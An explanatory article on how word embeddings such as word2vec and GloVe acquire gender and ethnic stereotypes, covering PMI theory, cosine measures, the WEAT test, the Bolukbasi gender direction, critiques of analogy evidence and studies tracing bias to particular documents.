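# Bias in word embeddings: stereotypes, toxicity and misrepresentation of protected groups

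## Word embeddings, stereotypes and protected groups

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word in language software. A program computes these numbers from a corpus (a large body of text), based on which words occur near each other. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so software can treat "sofa" and "couch" as near-equivalents without anyone entering that fact by hand. The numbers also reflect other patterns in the text, for example if writers mention women mostly alongside family and men mostly alongside careers. Since 2016 researchers have measured such patterns, tried to remove them, and disagreed about how much harm they do when the vectors are used in search engines, hiring software and chatbots.

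### From text to vectors

Computers once stored words as arbitrary whole numbers. Smith (2019) explains in *Contextual Word Representations* that two words with related meanings might get distant numbers, and that whatever a program had learned about one word did not carry over to similar words. For example, a program that had learned that "delightful" was a sign of a favourable film review could not apply this to "charming".

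The remedy relies on the distributional hypothesis, which linguists proposed in the 1950s. It holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, illustrates it with "ongchoi", a word borrowed from Cantonese. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious with garlic, goes well over rice and has leaves that suit salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar sentences.

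The simplest way for a program to reach the same guess is by counting. For every word in the corpus, it counts the neighbouring words, say the four on either side, and records the totals in a table with one row for each word and one column for each possible neighbour. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, the row for "cherry" has 442 under "pie" and 2 under "computer", while the row for "digital" has 5 and 1,670. Each row is that word's vector. A full row has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000, and nearly all of them are zero.

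Prediction gives shorter vectors that work better in practice. Word2vec, a software package from 2013, starts by giving every word a random vector. In the version known as skip-gram, the program then takes a real phrase such as "tablespoon of apricot jam" and pairs "apricot" with each of its neighbours. It also pairs "apricot" with words drawn at random, "aardvark" for instance. For each pair it computes the probability that the two words really did occur together:

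P = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · w))

Here w is the vector for "apricot", c is the vector for the other word, and c · w is their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries). The program then shifts the vectors slightly, so that the probability rises for "jam" and falls for "aardvark", and moves on to the next phrase. After training, users keep only the vectors, which commonly have 300 entries each. No entry has a clear meaning on its own. Research on stereotypes also very often uses two other packages, GloVe and fastText. GloVe learns from co-occurrence statistics for the whole corpus, while fastText also learns vectors for fragments of words, so it can handle words that were not in its training text.

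Because training on a large corpus is expensive, Smith writes, industry researchers with the necessary text and computers commonly trained word vectors once and published them for anyone to use. The contents of a single news archive or web crawl could therefore influence many programs.

The meaning of closeness between two words depends partly on the training settings. With a window of two words on either side, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" are other fictional schools, while with a window of five they are "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". Closeness can therefore mean that two words name similar things, or only that they belong to the same scene, as "coffee" and "cup" do. A link between "woman" and "kitchen" is of the second kind. Two runs on the same corpus can also give different results, because training begins with random vectors and draws random words. Jurafsky and Martin therefore recommend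 that anyone studying associations train several sets of vectors on resampled documents and average the results.

### Cosine similarity

To compare two vectors, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is again the dot product, and |a| is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The word "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry", based on the Wikipedia counts in the columns for "pie", "data" and "computer".

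An invented example shows how the same calculation can reflect a stereotype. Suppose the program counts only two neighbours, "project" and "children", in a very small corpus. "She" occurs 3 times near "project" and 4 times near "children", so its vector is (3, 4). The vector for "he" is (4, 3), for "nurse" (5, 12) and for "engineer" (15, 8). For "nurse" and "she", the dot product is 5 × 3 + 12 × 4 = 63 and the lengths are 13 and 5, so the cosine is 63/65, or about 0.97. The cosines for the other pairs are calculated the same way.

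| Word | Vector | Length | Cosine with "she" | Cosine with "he" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (5, 12) | 13 | 63/65 ≈ 0.97 | 56/65 ≈ 0.86 | +0.11 |
| engineer | (15, 8) | 17 | 77/85 ≈ 0.91 | 84/85 ≈ 0.99 | −0.08 |

Dividing by the lengths keeps common words from looking similar to everything. If "engineer" occurred twice as often and had the vector (30, 16), its cosines would not change. All four cosines are high, which is not in itself a sign of a stereotype. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) points out that "nurse" should be fairly close to both "woman" and "man", since all three refer to humans. A difference in closeness suggests bias. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), the most common measure in the field, is based on differences like the one in the last column, averaged over lists of words. The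 lean in the example comes entirely from neighbours that "nurse" and "she" share, because the example doesn't count how often the two words appear next to each other.

### Static, contextual and text embeddings

Word2vec, GloVe and fastText produce static embeddings, which give each word a single vector that stays the same in every sentence. This suits language rather poorly, because a word can have many meanings and its vector has to cover them all. Smith notes that WordNet, a lexical database that experts compiled by hand, lists more than thirty meanings for "get".

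A contextual embedding gives a word a different vector in each sentence, so "plant" has one vector in a gardening column and another in a story about car factories. ELMo, in 2018, and BERT, shortly afterwards, made this approach standard. BERT's training selects 15 per cent of the words in a text, hides most of them, and adjusts the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. The language models behind chatbots also compute contextual vectors. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, warn that the contextual vectors of two words picked at random can have a cosine close to 1, because a few entries with very large values dominate the sum. Researchers usually rescale the entries before comparing vectors, and a test designed for static vectors has to be adapted for contextual ones.

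Text embeddings represent a whole sentence or document as one vector. The crude way to make one is to average the vectors of the words in the text. Newer models learn from large collections of sentence pairs to place texts with similar meanings close together, and companies such as OpenAI sell access to their own text-embedding models. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) compares nine models that span all these types, from GloVe to OpenAI's. Each model turns the biography in a job applicant's CV into numbers, from which a second program predicts a suitability score.

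Search is the largest everyday use of embeddings. Older search engines needed the query and the document to share exact words, so a search for "physician" could miss a page about doctors. With text embeddings, the engine computes a vector for every document in advance, computes another for each query, and ranks the documents by the dot product of their vectors with the query's. Chatbots often use the same step to find passages that seem relevant to a question, and a language model then writes its answer from them (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, chapter on retrieval). Static embeddings are now old technology, but they remain useful to scholars of culture and language. A researcher can train one set of vectors for each decade of a historical corpus and trace how a word's meaning changes, as when "awful" moves from "full of awe" towards "terrible".

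### Stereotypes and protected groups

A stereotype is a widely held generalisation about the members of a social group, and it need not be hostile. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite psychological work on benevolent sexism, which credits women with pleasant traits such as helpfulness. They argue that linking women more strongly to even a flattering word like "attractive" can harm them if it weakens their link to a word like "professional".

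A protected group consists of people who share a trait, such as sex, race, religion or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The list of traits differs from country to country. Embeddings represent words, not people, so researchers have to choose words to stand for each group. They use pronouns for women and men, first names for ethnic groups, and labels such as "Muslim" or "deaf" for others. This works better for some groups than for others, because many first names indicate sex or ethnicity fairly well, but no set of names identifies people with a disability.

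### How the subject began, and two meanings of "bias"

In 2016, when word vectors were already in standard use, Bolukbasi and colleagues complained that none of the hundreds or thousands of papers on them had recognised how sexist they were, though they credited Schmidt with identifying the problem independently. They started from a well-known example of vector arithmetic, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman" gives a result whose nearest word is "queen". They examined what other analogies the arithmetic would complete, then proposed a way of editing the vectors. The following April, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which times how quickly people sort words into paired categories and treats a faster response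 as a sign of a stronger mental association. The adapted version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), uses cosine similarity between word vectors instead of reaction time.

The two groups of researchers meant different things by "bias". *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, a Princeton CITP blog post about a draft of the 2017 article, uses the word in a "morally neutral sense" to mean any regularity that a program learns from text. Some regularities are harmless, such as the link between flowers and pleasantness, some accurately reflect the world, such as the unequal numbers of women and men in certain occupations, and some are prejudices. The post argues that an algorithm has no good way to tell these apart, and that removing the associations must damage meaning because they make up what a word means. It recommends leaving the vectors alone and controlling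 how a system acts on them.

Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist, objected in a comment under the Princeton CITP post that "doctor" may correlate with "male" without maleness being part of its meaning. Bryson replied that a term's meaning is just the set of expectations people have about its use. Bolukbasi and colleagues in effect agreed with Daumé, since their method depends on separating words that refer to one sex by definition, such as "brother", from words that do not, such as "flight attendant". They held that "brother" should lie nearer to "man" than to "woman", and that "flight attendant" should lie equally near to both.

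Collecting more text will not settle which of these positions is right. The vector for "nurse" might be closer to "she" than to "he" because most nurses are women, or because writers regard nursing as women's work, and the cosine similarities would be the same in either case. Even an accurate association can lead to unfair treatment. Most nurses are women, but software that marked down a male applicant for a nursing post for that reason would still treat him unfairly. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, call bias and fairness "essentially contested concepts", with several definitions in use that sometimes conflict.

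### Harms, and what the evidence has to show

Much of the literature divides the possible harms into two types. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes jobs, credit or other goods unfairly between groups. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the hypothetical example of someone searching for a computer science doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory offers 127 nearly identical student pages. If the vectors place computing terms nearer to male names, the search engine may rank John's page above Mary's even though only the names differ. Representational harm is the harm of portraying a group as lesser, stereotyping it or leaving it out, and it can occur without a decision about any particular person.

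The evidence on word vectors therefore has to answer three questions:

1. Do the vectors carry stereotypes about protected groups?
2. Do those stereotypes cause applications to treat people unfairly?
3. Is the portrayal itself a harm, even where no decision depends on it?

Finding a stereotype in word embeddings does not by itself show unfair treatment or a harmful portrayal. Tests on the vectors alone, which researchers call intrinsic measures, can establish that a stereotype is present, but an application may ignore it or cancel it out. Showing that the vectors cause unfair treatment requires an extrinsic measure, based on the application's errors or decisions, and some way of excluding other causes. In recruitment, for example, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys note that the suitability scores human recruiters gave in the past may already be biased. A program that learns to reproduce such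 scores could favour men whatever vectors it used. Whether a portrayal is harmful in itself is partly a question of values, which measurement cannot answer. Experiments can, however, test whether stereotyped output changes how people see others or themselves.

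## How word counts turn into stereotyped vectors

A stereotype in the vectors must come from the counts of neighbouring words in the corpus or from the way training compresses those counts into a few hundred numbers for each word. Mathematical work since 2014 lets researchers estimate how much each contributes.

### The balance that training reaches

Skip-gram training raises the dot product of two words' vectors each time the words occur together in the text, and lowers it each time the same pair is drawn at random. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg calculated the value at which these adjustments cancel in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*.

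Let x be the dot product of word w and context word c, n(w, c) the number of times they occur together, n(w) and n(c) their separate totals, and N the number of pairs in the corpus. The real occurrences push x up with a total force of n(w, c) / (1 + exp(x)), which weakens as x grows. If the program draws k random words for every real neighbour, it draws this particular pair about k × n(w) × n(c) / N times, and each draw pushes x down with a force of 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The two forces are equal when

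x = w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

PMI(w, c) = log [ n(w, c) × N / (n(w) × n(c)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which linguists used long before word2vec, compares the number of times two words occur together with the number expected by chance. PMI is zero when the two numbers are equal and negative when the words occur together less often than expected. The log k term lowers every value by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison of "nurse" and "she" with "nurse" and "he".

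GloVe reaches a similar result by a more direct route. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, began with ratios of probabilities. In their corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. For "water" and "fashion", which do not distinguish ice from steam, the ratios were 1.36 and 0.96. To preserve such ratios as differences between vectors, they fitted

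w · c + b(w) + b(c) = log n(w, c)

where b(w) and b(c) are offsets that the program learns for each word. If the offsets came out equal to log n(w) and log n(c), the dot product would again be PMI, apart from a constant. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, cite a conjecture that this is roughly what happens.

Some invented counts show how PMI works. Suppose a corpus yields 500,000 pairs of neighbouring words, and each word in the table below appears in 2,000 of them. Any two of these words would then be paired 2,000 × 2,000 / 500,000 = 8 times by chance. Each cell gives the actual count, followed by the PMI. The logarithms are base 2, which makes the PMI values whole numbers and changes only their unit.

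| Context word | "nurse" | "female" | "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| midwife | 32 (+2) | 32 (+2) | 2 (−2) |
| matron | 32 (+2) | 16 (+1) | 4 (−1) |
| sergeant | 16 (+1) | 2 (−2) | 32 (+2) |

"Nurse" appears with "midwife" 32 times, four times as often as expected by chance, and the base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2. Each of the three columns, read as a vector, has a length of 3. The dot product of "nurse" and "female" is 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 4, so their cosine is 4/(3 × 3), or about 0.44. For "nurse" and "male", the cosine is about −0.44.

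### "Male nurse" and the female lean of "nurse"

Suppose that in the same corpus "nurse" occurs 16 times next to "male" and 8 times next to "female", so that the PMIs are +1 and 0. These counts link nurses with men, while the cosines above link them with women. The counts measure direct, or first-order, association, which is how often two words occur near each other. The cosines measure second-order association, which is how much two words share the same neighbours.

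Bolukbasi and colleagues noted that "male nurse" appears several times more often in real text than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" many times more often than "male quarterback". Counting such phrases would make "nurse" a more masculine word than "quarterback". But in the Google News vectors, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male".

The phrase counts are misleading because people write down what is unusual. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme coined the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times but "breathed" only 725,000 times, and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time". They attribute this partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that speakers leave out what the listener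 already knows. For example, a writer who expects readers to picture a nurse as a woman writes "male nurse" for a man but only "nurse" for a woman.

But the male lean of direct counts doesn't extend much beyond that phrase. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, counted words within a ten-word window in English Wikipedia, using lists such as "she", "her" and "daughter" for women and "he", "his" and "son" for men. "Nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to occur near the women's words as near the men's. Gordon and Van Durme point out that people often reveal an expectation without stating it, as in "both my legs hurt", which assumes that a person has two legs. Similarly, "the nurse took off her coat" reveals the nurse's sex without stating it, which would explain why the pronouns near "nurse" lean female while the adjective leans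 male. So the female lean of the vector for "nurse" does not come from second-order association alone.

In *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) trained skip-gram vectors on English Wikipedia, then used them to rebuild a vector for each word with one entry for every context word. They could then see which shared contexts made "nurse" more similar to the female words than to the male ones. The five strongest were "midwife", "nurse", "matron", "nursing" and "Filipina". The strongest in the male direction were "enlisted", "surgeon", "sergeant", "apprenticed" and "electrician".

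Rekabsaz and colleagues treat this as a defect. "Midwife" names an occupation, so a cosine that depends on it mixes similarity of work with association with women. They prefer to add up the rebuilt direct associations with words such as "she" and "woman", which in their tests agreed better with US employment figures. Their objection is about how researchers should measure a corpus, and software that relies on cosines still uses the mixture. "Nurse" leans female partly because "midwife" and "matron" do, so editing only the sentences that mention nurses would leave some of the lean in place.

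Newer theory supports the view that gender in the vectors comes from a pattern across much of the vocabulary. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and assume that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. They then derive that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" exactly equals "queen" in vectors built from PMI. Their model also explains an earlier finding that such analogies survive when researchers delete all the direct pairings, such as "man" with "woman" and "king" with "queen", from the data. They tested the model on standard analogies from grammar, geography and family terms, not on stereotypes, but the derivation does not depend on whether an attribute belongs to a word by definition or by prejudice.

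### Tracing a score to particular documents

If stereotypes come from word counts in documents, it should be possible to identify the documents that contribute most. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2019) defines a document's contribution as the bias score of the full corpus minus the score after removing that document and retraining. The paper mostly uses a WEAT effect size as the score. This is calculated by measuring how much closer each science or arts word lies to male words than to female words, subtracting the arts average from the science average, and dividing by the standard deviation across all the science and arts words.

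Retraining once per document was out of the question, because their larger corpus contained 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. They therefore adapted influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates how a fitted model would change if some of its data changed. For each word the estimate is

new vector ≈ old vector − (1/V) H⁻¹ (g′ − g)

Here V is the size of the vocabulary. The gradient g gives the direction in which GloVe's fitting error for that word rises fastest, g′ is the same gradient after subtracting the document's word counts, and H describes how sharply the error curves. H would be far too large to handle for a whole GloVe model, so Brunet and colleagues held the context vectors and offsets fixed, which allowed them to solve for each word separately. They needed to do this only for the test words whose counts the document affected.

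To check the estimates, they removed sets of documents and retrained GloVe five times on what was left. They could not check single documents, because two training runs on the same text differ by more than a typical article contributes. In the smaller corpus, 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia, they also compared their choice of documents with a simpler one based on changes in PMI.

| Documents removed | Change in score, influence estimate | Change in score, PMI method |
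|---|---|---|
| 10 | −40% | −4% |
| 30 | −57% | −23% |
| 100 | −147% | −50% |
| 300 | −187% | −67% |

A fall of more than 100 per cent means the association reversed, with science words lying nearer to the female words than arts words did. Removing 1,000 articles from the *New York Times* corpus, or 0.07 per cent of the total, was enough to reverse the association, which had originally scored 1.14. The documents that affected the GloVe score also affected the word2vec score, though less strongly. Removing 10,000 of them, less than 1 per cent of the corpus, cut the word2vec score from 1.35 to 0.11, with no significant loss of accuracy on analogies.

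The predictions closely matched the results of retraining. Across two corpora and two tests (the other compared musical instruments and weapons), the squared correlation was between 0.986 and 0.997. The estimates were too small when removing documents reversed the association, but they still ranked the sets correctly. Of the 40 targeted sets of documents, 38 changed a score significantly when removed, compared with two of the 36 randomly chosen sets.

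The articles that raised the science score most were mainly about the work of male scientists and engineers, including several obituaries of astronomers and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences. Articles that lowered it included interviews with women scientists and a report on the glass ceiling in astronomy. Judging by their subjects, most of these articles weren't hostile to women. An accurate obituary of a male astronomer strengthens the association just as a sexist remark would, because the program receives only the words. Some of the most influential articles contained no science or arts test words, only synonyms, which is direct evidence that second-order association matters.

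The ranking also depends on the choice of test words. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. A rare word's vector is learned from few occurrences, so a handful of articles can change it a lot. A test with more common science words would probably have identified different articles and required removing more of them.

### When vectors exaggerate the corpus

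Levy and Goldberg's formula holds exactly only if the vectors have enough entries to fit every pair of words independently. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this ideal case as a benchmark. They avoided WEAT, which they consider unreliable, and measured a word's lean by its dot product with a difference such as "man" minus "woman", divided by the length of that difference. If training reproduces the PMI values perfectly, and the context vectors are simply a scaled copy of the word vectors, they showed that for a pair of words x and y

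lean of w = A × log [ p(w | x) / p(w | y) ]

where p(w | x) is the probability of finding w near x, and A depends on x and y but not on w. In this ideal case the vectors carry the same association as the corpus. A word that is equally likely near "man" and "woman" has a lean of zero, and any other result comes from error in the fit.

Ethayarajh and colleagues then trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and compared the lean in the corpus with the lean in the vectors, averaged over ten pairs such as "she" and "he". The table gives the average size of the lean, whichever sex it favours.

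| Words | Number | Lean in corpus | Lean in vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition ("queen") | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Stereotyped ("nurse") | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Randomly chosen others ("ballpark") | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Training therefore left most of the vocabulary about as gendered as it was in the corpus, but nearly doubled the lean of stereotyped words. "Nurse" went from −0.190 in the corpus to −1.047 in the vectors (negative numbers lean female). The effect varied by word. "Doctor" leaned slightly female in the corpus and less so in the vectors, and "architect" moved from a slight female lean to a male one.

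Their explanation is second-order association. Vectors with few entries cannot fit every pair, so words that share many neighbours end up closer than their direct association warrants. Short vectors leave plenty of room for such error. In Levy and Goldberg's tests on Wikipedia, with five random words per real neighbour, vectors of 100 entries missed the training objective's best possible value by 39 per cent, and vectors of 1,000 entries missed it by 7 per cent. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives a related account, in which longer vectors retain finer patterns in the counts. Shorter vectors would then keep a broad pattern such as gender and lose the details that distinguish one nurse-like word from another.

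The measured exaggeration depends on two estimated constants in A, and an error in either would change the corpus figures. But it would change them by about the same factor for all three groups, so it can't explain why stereotyped words grew more gendered and random words did not. The selection of words is a more serious concern. Ethayarajh and colleagues took their stereotyped words from Bolukbasi and colleagues' list of analogies, which was itself generated from word vectors. Words with an unusually strong gender association in those vectors were therefore more likely to be on the list. Bolukbasi and colleagues' vectors were trained on Google News and Ethayarajh and colleagues' on Wikipedia, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

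### Writers who are missing from the corpus

The formulas have no term for who wrote the text. The program adds up the counts from all documents, so a group that writes more contributes more to the total. Suppose one group writes 9,500 sentences about nurses, with women's words in 80% of them and men's words in the rest, while another group writes 500, with women's words in half and men's words in the other half. The totals are 7,600 + 250 = 7,850 for women's words and 1,900 + 250 = 2,150 for men's. The pooled ratio is about 3.7 to 1, close to the larger group's 4 to 1. Because the vectors are computed from these totals, nobody could recover the smaller group's usage from them.

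Brunet and colleagues suggest that their method could attribute bias to individual authors, but they did not test this. The method can estimate the effect of removing any text, but not of adding text that pairs two words that never appear together in the original corpus, because the logarithm of a zero count is undefined. Text from new writers would often contain such pairs, so measuring its effect would require collecting it and training again. The added text could increase or reduce bias, since people outside the dominant group may hold the same stereotypes.

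Words that a small group uses for itself are also harder to represent. Researchers usually drop rare words before training, and the cut-offs in the work above ranged from 15 to 200 occurrences, so a word below the cut-off gets no vector. Among the remaining words, skip-gram fits frequent pairs more accurately than infrequent ones, and the experiments on news articles suggest that a few documents could determine the vector of a rare group name. Reporting bias may add to the problem, because if members of a group seldom name it when they write for each other, outsiders will have written much of the text in which the name appears. Bolukbasi and colleagues also warn that software trained on standard text may fail to process the dialects of minority groups.

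## Association tests on ready-made word vectors

The earliest tests for stereotypes used word vectors that others had already trained and published. Caliskan and colleagues chose such vectors partly to rule out suspicion that they had tuned the training towards a result. Using them also meant that any stereotype they found might appear in real software that used the same vectors.

### A gender direction in the Google News vectors

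Bolukbasi and colleagues worked with 300-dimensional word2vec vectors for 3 million words and phrases from Google News. They wrote that one might have expected little sexism in these vectors because many of the writers were professional journalists. They kept the 26,377 lower-case words and short phrases among the 50,000 most frequent entries and rescaled every vector to length 1.

Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a vector for the difference between the two words. A single pair is an unreliable guide to gender because words have other uses. "Man" can also be a verb or an exclamation, and "grandfather" can mean to exempt someone from a new rule. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore computed the differences for ten pairs, including "woman" and "man", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions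 along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for far more of the variation than any other, and they called it the gender direction, g.

To check the pairs, crowd workers in the United States (people who do small paid tasks online) suggested words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that carry a gender stereotype, such as "sewing". The pair "she" and "he" alone sorted 92 per cent of the definitional words and 89 per cent of the stereotyped words correctly, counting a word as female if it lay closer to "she".

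On the line from "she" to "he", the occupations "homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian" lay at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper", "protege" and "philosopher" at the male end. Ten crowd workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, and their judgements agreed only moderately with the order in the vectors (a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean an identical order). The order in the Google News vectors agreed much better with the order in GloVe vectors from a web crawl (0.81), so it was not peculiar to one news archive or one training program.

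Bolukbasi and colleagues summarised the lean of a set of words as the average of |cos(w, g)|, which they called direct bias. It was 0.08 for 327 occupations. The formula drops the sign of the cosine, so it would give the same result if "nurse" leaned towards men and "skipper" towards women. Puttick, Ikae and colleagues (2025) point out in *A systematic review of bias detection methods for non-English word embeddings* that direct bias therefore measures departure from neutrality, whether or not it matches a stereotype.

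Gender can also affect the distance between two words that are neutral by definition. "Receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football". To estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lies along the gender direction g, rescaled the remainder, and computed the cosine again. The gender component is the proportion by which the cosine falls. It was 67 per cent for "receptionist" and "softball", but about zero for "pitcher" and "softball", which are related through the game itself.

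### Generating and rating analogies

For the analogy study, the program searched for pairs of words whose difference was nearly parallel to the difference between "she" and "he". It scored each pair x and y as

score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The limit on |x − y| keeps the angle between the two word vectors to at most 60 degrees, so the words have something in common besides gender. Without it, the best match for almost any word would be "her", because "her" is so feminine. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the 150 highest-scoring pairs and showed each to ten US crowd workers, who said whether it made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype.

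At least five of the ten workers judged 29 of the 150 pairs, or 19 per cent, to be stereotyped. These included "sewing" and "carpentry", "nurse" and "surgeon", and "cupcakes" and "pizzas". At least five judged 72 pairs appropriate, such as "queen" and "king" or "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer". The 150 pairs were those that best fitted the difference between "she" and "he", so the 19 per cent does not apply to the whole vocabulary.

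### Answers that the analogy procedure forbids

The analogy in the title of the 2016 paper, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", came from the older and more common arithmetic that turns "king" into "queen". In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) objected that the standard software never returns any of the three words in the query, so it could not have returned "computer programmer" however neutral the vectors were. Bolukbasi and colleagues had mentioned this rule in an appendix, but many people who repeated the analogy did not know about it. Nissim and colleagues removed the rule and reran the queries on the Google News vectors.

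| Query | Usual answer | Answer with input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The answers in the last column don't show that the vectors are unbiased either. On a standard set of factual analogies, accuracy fell from 74 to 21 per cent once the program could return the input words, mostly because it now gave answers such as "man is to king as woman is to king". This drop doesn't show that the vectors fail to link "queen" with women. The differences added and subtracted are short, so the result usually stays closest to the starting word. The nearest word is therefore poor evidence for or against bias.

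After Nissim and colleagues lifted its restrictions, the 2016 scoring formula still produced one famous result, pairing "he" and "doctor" with "she" and "nurse". But the formula cannot in practice pair "doctor" with both "he" and "she", because the difference between a word and itself is zero, which scores nothing. The result therefore shows that "nurse" differs from "doctor" in roughly the way that "she" differs from "he", not that the formula picked "nurse" over "doctor". The result also depends on the wording and the settings. With "man" and "woman" in place of "he" and "she", the formula gives "midwife" with the original vocabulary of 50,000 words and "gynecologist" with 100,000. A stricter limit on distance gives "doctors".

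Nissim and colleagues were more critical of the analogies about race and religion in a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues. The first version of that paper reversed its query by mistake, so it reported that black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police, when the program had returned the opposite pairing. Of the six analogies in the third version, Nissim and colleagues could not reasonably reproduce four, even among the top ten answers. Researchers who search a long list of answers for an offensive one will often find one.

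These objections don't affect the order of occupations along the gender direction, because producing that order doesn't involve forbidding any answers. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors encode human biases, and object only to using analogies to show this.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The WEAT avoids analogies by comparing whole lists of words. It needs two lists of target words, X and Y, such as names of flowers and of insects, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. For each target word w, the program computes

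s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive value means that w lies closer to A on average. The test statistic adds up these values for X and subtracts the total for Y:

s(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

To check whether the result could be due to chance, the program pools the target words and splits them into two equal lists in every possible way. The p-value is the share of these splits that give a larger statistic than the original lists do. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), which applies the test to European languages, explains that this guards against large effects that arise only from how the vectors are spread out. When there are too many splits to try, researchers use a random sample. For example, *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) used 100,000.

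The effect size divides the difference between the two lists by the variation among all the target words:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / SD of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

The maximum effect size is 2, as Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) noted in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a draft of the 2017 article. The effect size reaches 2 when every word in X has one value and every word in Y has another. If the values are +c and −c, the means differ by 2c and the standard deviation is c, so the effect size is 2c/c = 2.

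The invented corpus from the first section gives a small example. "He" is again (4, 3) and "she" is (3, 4), and each is the only word in its attribute list. X contains "engineer" (15, 8) and a new word, "mechanic" (12, 5). Y contains "nurse" (5, 12) and "librarian" (8, 15).

| Word | List | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | X | 0.988 | 0.906 | +0.082 |
| mechanic | X | 0.969 | 0.862 | +0.108 |
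| nurse | Y | 0.862 | 0.969 | −0.108 |
| librarian | Y | 0.906 | 0.988 | −0.082 |

The mean is 0.095 for X and −0.095 for Y, a difference of 0.190. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.096, so d is 0.190/0.096, or about 1.98. The test statistic is 0.38. The six ways to divide four words into two pairs give 0.38, 0.05, 0, 0, −0.05 and −0.38. None gives a higher value than the real division, but a random division would match it one time in six, so four words are too few to establish anything. With eight words in each list, there are 12,870 divisions, and a very small p-value becomes possible.

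In this example, d is almost at its maximum, although no word's two cosines differ by more than 0.11. Dividing every s by ten would leave d unchanged, so a large d means that the two lists separate cleanly, not that the association is strong. With only one word in each target list, d is always 2 or −2 unless the two words have equal s values.

### Results beside the human ones

Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from published studies with the Implicit Association Test (IAT). They used GloVe vectors for 2.2 million words, trained on 840 billion words of web text, and repeated the tests with the Google News vectors. All but two of the rows below have a human result for comparison. The other two use names from a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent nearly 5,000 CVs to employers in the United States. CVs with European American names received 50 per cent more interview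 offers.

| Comparison | Human d | d, GloVe | d, Google News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments and weapons, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American and African American names, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Names from the CV experiment, original pleasant and unpleasant words | – | 1.50 | 1.24 |
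| Names from the CV experiment, newer pleasant and unpleasant words | – | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male and female names, career or family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
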